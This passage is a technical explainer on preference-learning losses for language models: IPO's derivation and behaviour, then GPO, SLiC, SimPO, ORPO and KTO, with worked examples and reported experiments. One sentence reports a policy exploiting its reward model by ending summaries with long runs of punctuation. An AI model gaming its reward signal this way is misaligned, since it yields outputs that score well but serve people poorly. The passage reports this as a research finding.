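with $h_\pi(y,y')$ denoting the margin of $y$ over $y'$. There is one such equation for every pair of answers, and the optimal policy satisfies all of them. Azar and colleagues turn this system of root-finding problems into a single loss by squaring the errors:

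$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y')-\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

This loss is not yet usable. Estimating an answer's average win probability would take many comparisons against many opponents, and most datasets have one label per pair. The step that makes IPO practical is Proposition 3, which replaces the difference in win probabilities with the label. Let $I$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y$ and 0 if they preferred $y'$. Then $L(\pi)$ and

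$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y')-\frac{I}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

This isn't obvious, because the two targets disagree on individual pairs. The average label for a pair is $p^*(y\succ y')$, which generally differs from $p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)$. They agree only after averaging over all pairs. To see why, write $a(y)=\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, so that $h_\pi(y,y')=a(y)-a(y')$, and shorten $p^*(y\succ\mu)$ to $p_y$. Expanding both squares gives the same $h^2$ term, some terms without the policy, and a cross-term. The cross-terms are equal too:

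$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I]=\mathbb{E}[a(y)\,p_y]-\mathbb{E}[a(y')(1-p_{y'})]=\mathbb{E}[(2p_y-1)\,a(y)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,(p_y-p_{y'})]=2\,\mathbb{E}[a(y)\,p_y]-2\,\mathbb{E}[a(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[p_y]=\mathbb{E}[(2p_y-1)\,a(y)]$$

The second line uses $\mathbb{E}[p_y]=1/2$, which holds because a model playing against itself wins half the time.

The proof assumes that both answers are drawn independently from the same $\mu$. Developers who pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, as the Olmo 3 team did for DPO, break that assumption. They can still minimise the IPO loss on such pairs, but Proposition 3 no longer guarantees that doing so maximises the win probability.

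One simplification remains. A labelled pair can enter the loss in either order, as $(y_w,y_l)$ with $I=1$ or as $(y_l,y_w)$ with $I=0$. Using both orders reduces the variance of the estimate. Writing $h$ for the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one, the average of the two terms is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\tau\right)^2+h^2\right]=\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

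Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so a pair with a margin of 2.0 has a loss of 9. At $\tau=1$ the target is 0.5, and the same pair has a loss of 2.25 because its margin is too large. (The algorithm in the original paper multiplies the loss by $\tau$, which rescales the gradient but leaves the minimum where it is.)

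When annotators disagree, the labels for A over B pull the margin towards $1/(2\tau)$ and the labels for B over A pull it towards $-1/(2\tau)$. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A, the squared error is smallest at $h=(2q-1)/(2\tau)$. DPO's optimum for the same labels is $h=\frac1\beta\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $\tau$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1:

| Labels favouring A | DPO's optimal margin | IPO's optimal margin |
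|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Like DPO, IPO treats a single label as a unanimous preference, so it also sets the wrong margin when people actually prefer one response to the other 80 to 20. But its error is smaller: IPO sets a margin of 5.0 instead of 3.0, while DPO sets an infinite margin instead of 13.9.

### When the optimum is unique

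Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the only minimum of $L(\pi)$, local or global. The theorem requires $\mu$ and the reference model to have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same answers, and it applies only to policies with that support.

The proof gives each answer its own logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability. The margins are linear in the logits, so the loss is a convex quadratic. Its only flat direction is adding the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the policy. A language model can't set each answer's logit separately, so the theorem describes the target of training but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on the network's weights will reach it.

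The support condition matters because, without it, very different policies can minimise the loss. In the paper's counterexample, the reference model is uniform over three answers, A, B and C, but $\mu$ produces only A and B. The loss then fixes the ratio of A to B but does not constrain the probability of C. Suppose A always beats B and $\tau=0.1$. One policy gives A about 99.3% and B 0.7%. Another gives A 1%, B 0.007% and C the remaining 99%. Both have the required A-to-B ratio of 148 to 1, so both have zero loss.

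A language model gives some probability to almost any string, and a finite dataset contains very few of them, so nearly every possible answer is in C's position. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to IPO, arguing that the loss keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value. Both answers can therefore become less probable under IPO, which fits the falls in probability that Razin and colleagues measured with both IPO and DPO.

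### Pulling back a margin that overshoots

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=-2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}-h\right)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the same as in DPO, and only the factor in front differs. With $\tau$ and $\beta$ at 0.1:

| Margin $h$ | DPO's push on the margin | IPO's push on the margin |
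|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | −10 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | −90 |

Only the pattern within each column is meaningful, because the columns have different scales and multiplying either loss by a constant would change its values. As the margin grows, DPO's push shrinks but stays positive, while IPO's falls linearly, reaches zero at the target, and then reverses. If training on other pairs raises a pair's margin to 10, the IPO loss on that pair lowers it back toward the target.

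*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) splits the loss into two terms, which makes this behaviour easier to see. Expanding the square, dropping the constant and multiplying by $\tau$ gives $-h+\tau h^2$. The first term pushes every margin up with the same strength. The second pulls each margin towards zero in proportion to its size, and the two balance at $1/(2\tau)$. If the answers come from the reference model, the average of $h^2$ is twice the variance of the policy's log-ratios. The second term therefore penalises the policy for changing the log-probabilities of some answers more than others.

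IPO's linear push is a disadvantage for the negative margins on the left of the table, because it has no upper limit. A pair with a margin of −10 gets three times the push of an untrained pair, and one at −50 would get eleven times. DPO's push can never exceed twice its initial value. Some pairs with very negative margins are mislabelled, and IPO gives these more influence as their margins become more negative.

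### Experiments with two, three and four answers

Azar and colleagues begin their tests of IPO with two possible answers, A and B, where A always wins. The reference model and $\mu$ are both uniform. An opponent drawn from $\mu$ is A half the time, which gives A an even chance, and B the other half, which A always beats, so A's average win probability is 3/4. B's is 1/4. Putting these into the formula for the optimal policy gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$:

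| $\tau$ | A's probability under IPO | A's probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |

So $\tau$ works as a control under IPO, although a small value still produces a policy that almost always picks A.

For three answers, they trained a policy instead of calculating the optimal one, because the formula requires the true win probabilities and a dataset contains only sampled preferences. The dataset, D1, has three labels: A over B, B over C, and A over C. The policy is a softmax over three numbers, starting from a uniform reference. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing A at every value of $\tau$ they tried. IPO stayed close to uniform when $\tau$ was large. Results varied so little between seeds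 that the confidence intervals are hard to see on the plots.

The IPO loss on D1 can be minimised by hand. At $\tau=10$ the resulting policy gives the three answers probabilities of 34%, 33% and 32%. At $\tau=1$ the probabilities are 45%, 32% and 23%, and at $\tau=0.1$ they are 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1%.

The four-answer example contains a cycle. Each row gives the probability that one answer beats each of the others:

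| | vs $y_1$ | vs $y_2$ | vs $y_3$ | vs $y_4$ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| $y_2$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| $y_3$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| $y_4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau=0.1$ IPO picks $y_4$, which beats every other answer, while DPO picks $y_1$, because its 99% win rate against $y_2$ skews the fit in its favour. The claim about DPO doesn't hold for an exact fit with uniform sampling. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their row sums, which puts $y_4$ first. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for $y_4$, 0.26 for $y_1$, 0.00 for $y_3$ and −0.26 for $y_2$. DPO's optimum uses these scores, so it also picks $y_4$. Drawing the pair $y_1$–$y_2$ much more often than the others, or having an unlucky small sample of labels,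 could put $y_1$ first.

IPO and DPO still regularise differently after the correction. With $\tau=0.1$ and a uniform reference, IPO's optimum gives $y_4$ a probability of 78%, while DPO's gives it 99.98%.

The answer IPO favours can also depend on how the answers were sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and the distribution that produced the answers, which separates the effects of the last two. If 70% of opponents in the four-answer example were $y_2$ and each of the other answers made up 10%, $y_1$ would have an average win probability of 0.79 and $y_4$ 0.73, so with a uniform reference IPO would pick $y_1$ too. This reversal can happen only if no set of scores can explain the preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so changing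 the mix of opponents alters the gaps between average win probabilities but not their order.

Azar and colleagues did not train language models with IPO and left that to future work. Their experiments show that the loss behaves as the theory predicts when the policy can set each answer's probability independently.

### The same target for clear and marginal preferences

With one label per pair, IPO has the same target for a pair that everyone would judge alike and a pair that is nearly a tie. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) explains the consequences using the implicit reward gap, $\tau h$, for which IPO always aims for 1/2. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to a 62% chance that the preferred response wins, so IPO exaggerates preferences weaker than 62% and understates stronger ones. Rho argues that this protects against overfitting on easy pairs but can be too conservative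 on informative ones, and proposes using a reward model to adapt the strength of the training signal to each pair.

IPO's derivation partly justifies the uniform target, which arises because each label is all-or-nothing. Averaging many labels recovers the right margin, as the table of DPO's and IPO's optima shows. Even with one label per pair, a network that generalises across similar pairs will average their labels to some extent. If one style of answer wins 60% of the time over thousands of prompts, the contradictory labels should hold its average margin well below the target. How much a real model averages has to be measured, but it probably averages less when it trains long enough to memorise individual pairs.

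### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Like DPO, IPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so it can leave the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that if the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is more than $1/(2\tau)$ below that of the rejected answer, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. For example, if the gap is 8 and $\tau=0.1$, the loss reaches zero once training has narrowed the gap by 5. The remaining gap of 3 makes the rejected answer about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and more training won't narrow it because the loss is already at its minimum.

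DPO has no such hard limit when the labels are unanimous, but in practice it also fails to correct most of these pairs. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

Two suggested fixes for misranked pairs are a larger target for IPO and a separate target for each pair that allows for the reference model's error. A larger target means a smaller $\tau$, which loosens the regularisation on every pair to fix some of them. Separate targets avoid this, but require very large changes on pairs where the chosen answer is much longer. Length accounts for some of the apparent errors. On one dataset, a DPO-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model ranked 42% of pairs correctly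 by total log-probability and 53% by average log-probability per token.

It's also unclear whether correcting the rankings would improve the model's answers. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was near the reference model, but later the win rate fell as ranking accuracy kept improving. The KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference model's preferences, and these include a few mistakes.

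### A consistent label that narrows the gap

Fixed targets also have an odd effect on rankings. Suppose a dataset says that A beats B and B beats C, and $\tau=0.1$. IPO can satisfy both labels exactly with a margin of 5 for A over B and 5 for B over C, which puts A ahead of C by 10. Now add the label that A beats C. It agrees with everything already in the data, but its target is also 5, so the loss pulls A and C together. Writing $u$ and $v$ for the two adjacent margins, the total loss is

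$$(u-5)^2+(v-5)^2+(u+v-5)^2$$

This is smallest at $u=v=3.33$, so the extra evidence for the ranking reduces A's lead over C from 10 to 6.67. The effect grows with the length of the ranking. For ten answers, using only adjacent pairs would put the first answer 45 ahead of the last, while using every pair would put it 9 ahead.

Under IPO's objective, however, 6.67 is the correct value. With all three pairs equally represented, as in D1, A's average win probability against a uniformly drawn opponent is 5/6 and C's is 1/6. Dividing the difference, 2/3, by $\tau=0.1$ gives 6.67. The lead of 10 came from leaving out the A–C pair, which breaks Proposition 3's assumption that the two answers are drawn independently. Developers who convert rankings into pairs will therefore get different policies from the same annotations depending on whether they keep all the pairs or only the adjacent ones.

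### Summing or averaging over tokens

Unlike in the toy problems, a language model's answers consist of many tokens. IPO's derivation uses the probability of a whole answer, so the log-ratios in $h$ are sums over tokens. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) writes the loss this way, but some implementations divide each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in that answer.

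For IPO, that choice changes the meaning of the target. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of +2.0, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens and a total of −3.0. The summed margin is 5.0, exactly on target at $\tau=0.1$, but the averaged margin is only $0.02-(-0.06)=0.08$. To reach 5 with averages, the policy would have to, for example, multiply the probability of every chosen token by about 12 and divide that of every rejected token by about 12. This is impossible for the many chosen tokens whose probability is already above 1/12. In practice the margin would stay far below the target, so IPO would keep pushing it up with almost constant strength and would lose the pull-back that distinguishes it from DPO.

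*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Azar, points out that the original IPO paper didn't discuss averaging log-likelihoods, but that the implementation in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for preference training, does average them. It cites code change 1265 as the source of the averaging. The release notes for TRL 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, report a correction to the IPO loss that led to consistent results in newer experiments, and the number 1265 falls within the range of changes that the release covers. IPO results from before and after the correction are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same $\tau$.

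Grinsztajn and colleagues also justify averaging. They define a transformed policy in which an answer's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solve the usual KL-regularised problem for that policy, and transform the solution back. The partition functions cancel, leaving the original loss with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length. Averaged IPO is therefore principled, but it solves a different problem from the original IPO derivation.

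They then compared the two versions on Reddit summaries, using Llama-2-7B and scoring the results with a separate reward model. The best $\tau$ was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages, corresponding to targets of 50 per answer and 1.67 per token. The summaries were a few dozen tokens long, so the two targets allow changes of roughly similar size. The averaged version's reward rose more slowly, peaked higher, and ended at a similar level. For summaries of the same length, it scored higher during the first one and a half passes through the data. Later it was more prone to exploiting the reward model, with some summaries ending in long runs of punctuation. DPO showed the same pattern. Since only a reward model scored the summaries, the experiment is better evidence about how to set $\tau$ than about which version people would prefer.

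According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI has since used length-normalised preference losses in production models, although with DPO's logistic function rather than IPO's square. Hugging Face's TRL library still offers IPO as an option in its DPO trainer. The current manual page, *DPO Trainer*, equates the `beta` setting with the paper's $\tau$, with a default of 0.1, but doesn't mention averaging. If the loss sums over tokens, that default limits the margin to 5 for a whole answer. If it averages over them, the target is 5 per token, which is three times the best value in the summarisation experiment and probably too high to restrain the policy at all.

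## Other loss functions: GPO, SLiC, SimPO, ORPO and KTO

DPO and IPO compute the same margin for each pair and differ only in the function they apply to it. Later methods either use other functions or drop part of the set-up, such as the reference model, the separate SFT stage or the pairs.

### One convex function of the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as a classification problem. The classifier has to predict which of two answers the annotator picked, and it is right when the chosen answer has a positive margin. Simply counting errors gives a step function, which has no useful slope, so statisticians have long replaced it with curves that are easier to minimise. Putting the scaled margin into such a curve $f$ gives a preference loss:

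$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

The logistic curve $\log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, and the squared curve $(z-1)^2$ gives IPO. The hinge $\max(0,1-z)$, used in support vector machines, gives a version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). In this notation IPO's target is $h=1/\beta$, so $\beta$ equals $2\tau$. Tang and colleagues require $f$ to be convex and to slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by increasing the margin.

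| Scaled margin $\beta h$ | DPO loss | DPO slope | IPO loss | IPO slope | SLiC loss | SLiC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | −0.88 | 9 | −6 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.38 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.25 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

Where the slope is negative, training raises the margin. Beyond $\beta h=1$, DPO still raises it weakly, IPO lowers it, and SLiC applies no gradient. SLiC's target is therefore finite, but its hinge loss won't bring a margin back if training on other pairs carries it past the target. The hinge also applies equal force to every pair below the target, so a mislabelled pair doesn't gain influence as its margin becomes more negative, unlike under IPO.

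The same recipe produces losses that nobody had used for preferences, including the exponential loss from the AdaBoost algorithm, a truncated squared loss that is flat beyond the target, and the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^z)^2$. (Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss as convex, but it is convex only above $z=-\ln 2$.)

### Why the losses act alike for small margins

Near $h=0$, a Taylor expansion approximates any smooth $f$ by a quadratic:

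$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta h)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

The linear term pushes margins up and the quadratic term pulls them towards zero, as in the two-term form of IPO's loss. The expansion is $0.69-\tfrac12\beta h+\tfrac18\beta^2h^2$ for DPO and $1-2\beta h+\beta^2h^2$ for IPO, where it is exact.

The constant has no effect on training and the learning rate can absorb the overall scale, which leaves the ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so for small margins DPO acts like IPO with half the $\beta$. At $\beta h=0.5$ the quadratic matches DPO's loss to three decimal places. But the quadratic has its minimum at $\beta h=2$, where DPO's true loss is still falling, and at $\beta h=4$ it gives 0.69 when the true loss is 0.02. The hinge has no curvature at zero, so its expansion has a linear term that favours larger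 margins but no quadratic term to penalise them. The hinge loss stops favouring larger margins only at the kink at $\beta h=1$.

### Offline regularisation is not a KL penalty

The quadratic term averages $h^2$ over the pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ when both answers come from the current policy instead of the dataset. Both terms penalise the same kind of deviation, but the quadratic term measures it only on the answers in the dataset.

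In the counterexample to IPO's uniqueness, the reference is uniform over A, B and C, but the data contain only A and B. A policy that gives C 98% and A and B 1% each has an offline penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from the reference is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.10.

Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the offline penalty while training language models to summarise Reddit posts. When $\beta$ was large and the policy stayed near the reference, the two rose together but differed in size, with the KL divergence going from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. With small $\beta$, the relationship was much looser. A developer who needs to limit the KL divergence therefore has to measure it directly.

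### Six losses on one summarisation task

Tang and colleagues then compared the six losses. In a synthetic test, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the summarisation dataset and to judge the results. They trained much smaller T5 policies for 20,000 steps, using nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they compared each policy's summaries with those of a strong policy trained online with feedback from the same preference model.

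Under every loss, the win rate rose with the KL divergence, peaked and then fell. The peaks had similar heights, all below about 15% against this opponent, and occurred at similar KL divergences. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others. The expansion predicts the direction of this difference for DPO and IPO. It fails for the exponential loss, which has the same ratio as IPO at zero but behaved like DPO, so the shape of the loss curve at larger margins evidently matters too.

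A second test used the original human labels, and Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best against the SFT model with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1. In direct comparisons at $\beta=0.1$, no loss beat another more than 53% of the time, and IPO's squared loss beat DPO's logistic loss 51% of the time. Sampling error on 2,000 comparisons is about two percentage points either way, so the choice of loss made little detectable difference, while a badly chosen $\beta$ substantially hurt performance. However, the test covered only one task and used small models.

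### IPO with other divergences

The penalty in the underlying objective can also change. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang et al., 2024) derives losses by minimising various divergences between the policy and the optimal policy, including DPO as one case. *Generalizing Offline Alignment Theoretical Paradigm with Diverse Divergence Constraints* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2024) stays closer to IPO. Its method, identity unified preference optimisation (IUPO), keeps IPO's identity function but allows other divergences in place of KL.

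Let $t=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and let the penalty be the average of a convex function $g(t)$ under the reference model. Repeating IPO's derivation with this penalty replaces each $\log t$ in the margin with $g'(t)$. For the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, $g'(t)$ is $\log\frac{2t}{1+t}$ up to a constant factor. Raising an answer to 100 times its reference probability adds 4.6 to its term under KL but only 0.68 under JS. Under JS, no increase can add more than 0.69. If the target margin is 5, the policy can therefore reach it only by cutting the rejected answer to below 0.7% of its reference probability, however much the chosen answer gains.

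Sun and colleagues report that the JS version beat IPO when they fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current chat models.

### The original SLiC

GPO's hinge loss differs from the method that gave it its name. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge to plain log-probabilities and add an SFT term:

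$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{sft}}\mid x)$$

Here $y_{\text{sft}}$ is an example answer to imitate, either from the SFT data or the best of several samples. The SFT term keeps the policy near its starting point, so training doesn't need a second copy of the model to do this. Winata and colleagues note that $\delta$ can be a constant or vary with the prompt.

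SLiC's hinge loss has no reference model, so it compares the policy's own log-probabilities for the two answers. With $\delta=1$, the loss reaches zero once the chosen answer is $e$ times as probable as the rejected one. If the SFT model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 8 below the rejected answer's, training with SLiC has to raise the difference by 9 to reach that point. IPO at $\tau=0.1$ has a target increase of only 5, which leaves the chosen answer less probable than the rejected one.

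When Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model directly on human comparisons, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. Summaries from the best checkpoint averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model and 27 for human summaries. Training on pairs sampled from the SFT model and ranked by another model converged reliably, with summaries of about 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the human comparisons caused the instability because the summaries being compared were written by other models.

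### SimPO: average log-probability and a required gap

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also remove the reference model, but they score an answer by its average log-probability per token. Write $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the averages of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss of simple preference optimisation (SimPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

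Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The averages per token are −0.8 and −1.0. With $\beta=2$ the reward gap is 0.4, which is 0.6 below $\gamma=1$, and the loss is 1.04.

Meng and colleagues call $\gamma$ a target margin and compare it to IPO's target, but IPO's loss is lowest at its target, while SimPO's loss keeps falling after the gap passes $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ keeps the gradient from shrinking until the gap is larger, but the gradient never reaches zero. With a higher $\gamma$, the trained models ranked more held-out pairs correctly, while their win rate first rose and then fell.

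SimPO addresses a mismatch in DPO, which measures reward relative to a reference model even though the policy generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that among training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected answer. SimPO removes the mismatch by training directly on the policy's average log-probability.

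Length normalisation is essential without a reference model. A long answer has a low total log-probability simply because it has more tokens. If training used totals, the chosen answer in the example would start 30 below the rejected one, and the pair would get nearly the full gradient weight. With the labels reversed, the shorter answer would start 30 above, and the pair would contribute almost nothing. The model would therefore learn mainly from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. DPO avoids most of this because the reference model also gives long answers low totals, and subtracting them cancels much of the effect.

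Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between answer length and average log-probability on held-out data was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Removing normalisation cut the length-controlled win rate of the Mistral model they trained from a base model from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead cut the win rate to 16.8%. Normalisation doesn't guarantee short answers, though. In the same setting, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's.

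SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70–140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but DPO can save the same amount by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance.

A drawback of SimPO is that nothing in its loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues relied on small learning rates and varied data to keep the KL divergence low. They saw no collapse with well-tuned settings, but acknowledged that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while degenerating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

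SimPO also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the Llama-3-8B base setting, the score fell from 46.3% after SFT to 31.5% after SimPO, compared with 38.7% after DPO. In another Llama-3 setting, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised the score from 55.7% to 64.1%, still below the original 68.7%.

SimPO also has an extra hyperparameter to tune, $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues tried twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and tuned the learning rate for both. When they improved the preference labels for one model, they changed $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3.

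### ORPO: supervised fine-tuning and preferences in one stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage as well as the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a problem in SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model only on chosen answers, the rejected answers became more probable too, because the loss taught the general style of the dialogues and contained no penalty for bad answers. ORPO adds a small penalty to the SFT loss:

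$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)\right]$$

ORPO defines $P$ as $e^{\bar\ell}$, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so it also normalises for length. The average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0 from the SimPO example give $P_w=0.45$ and $P_l=0.37$. The odds are 0.82 and 0.58, their ratio is 1.40, and the preference term is 0.54. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is $0.80+0.05=0.85$, nearly all of it from imitating the chosen answer.

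Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because odds separate the two answers without lowering the rejected answer's probability as much. If $P_w=0.5$, $P_l$ must fall to 0.125 to give a probability ratio of 4, but only to 0.2 to give an odds ratio of 4. This matters when the model is still learning the style that both answers share. The advantage disappears when both probabilities are small, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal.

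In ORPO, the odds ratio multiplies each answer's gradient by $1/(1-P)$. This factor is 1.1 at $P=0.1$ and 10 at $P=0.9$, so it amplifies the gradient for answers to which the model already assigns high probability. The ORPO paper mistakenly describes it as an amplification when $P$ is low.

ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, compared with four for standard DPO, and skips a training stage. The SFT term also seems to protect mathematical ability. In Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B base setting, ORPO raised the GSM8K score from 46.3% to 50.0%, while DPO and SimPO lowered it.

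But using a single stage may reduce quality. Meng and colleagues got better results by starting ORPO from an SFT model than from a base model, but this gives up ORPO's main convenience, which is skipping the separate SFT stage. Hong and colleagues found that ORPO gave less varied answers to the same prompt than DPO. When they sampled five answers per prompt from Phi-2 models, the average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, where 1 means the answers' embeddings point in the same direction. ORPO's answers to different prompts were less alike than DPO's. One of their comparisons, on Llama-2, had no working DPO baseline because they couldn't evaluate the DPO model's output at all.

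### KTO: single answers marked good or bad

All the methods so far need two answers to the same prompt, but chat applications more often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) for this kind of data. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it.

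Let $r$ be the log-ratio of policy to reference for one answer, and $z_0$ the reference point. The loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{good answer:}\quad&\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big]\\ \text{bad answer:}\quad&\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]\end{aligned}$$

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. If training raises the log-ratios of all answers the policy is likely to give, $z_0$ rises too, so the log-ratios of good answers don't increase relative to it. Sampling enough answers to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's answer, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge this estimate is biased. Removing $z_0$ lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.0 points.

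With $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=2$ and both weights at 1, a good answer with a log-ratio $r$ of 10 has a loss of 0.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to $r$ has magnitude 0.021, close to the maximum of 0.025 at $r=z_0$. At a log-ratio of −48, the magnitude is only 0.0007. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to answers that the policy finds very hard to fit, while DPO gives such pairs its largest weight and IPO's gradient on them grows without limit. This helps when the labels are wrong, but KTO underfits when the labels are right and the examples are difficult. For that case, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

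The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, and KTO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In another, they used KTO to train Mistral 7B on one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model's win rate against human-written and other target answers was 63%, compared with 60% for DPO on full pairs. The error margins were nearly four points each, so this test shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO.

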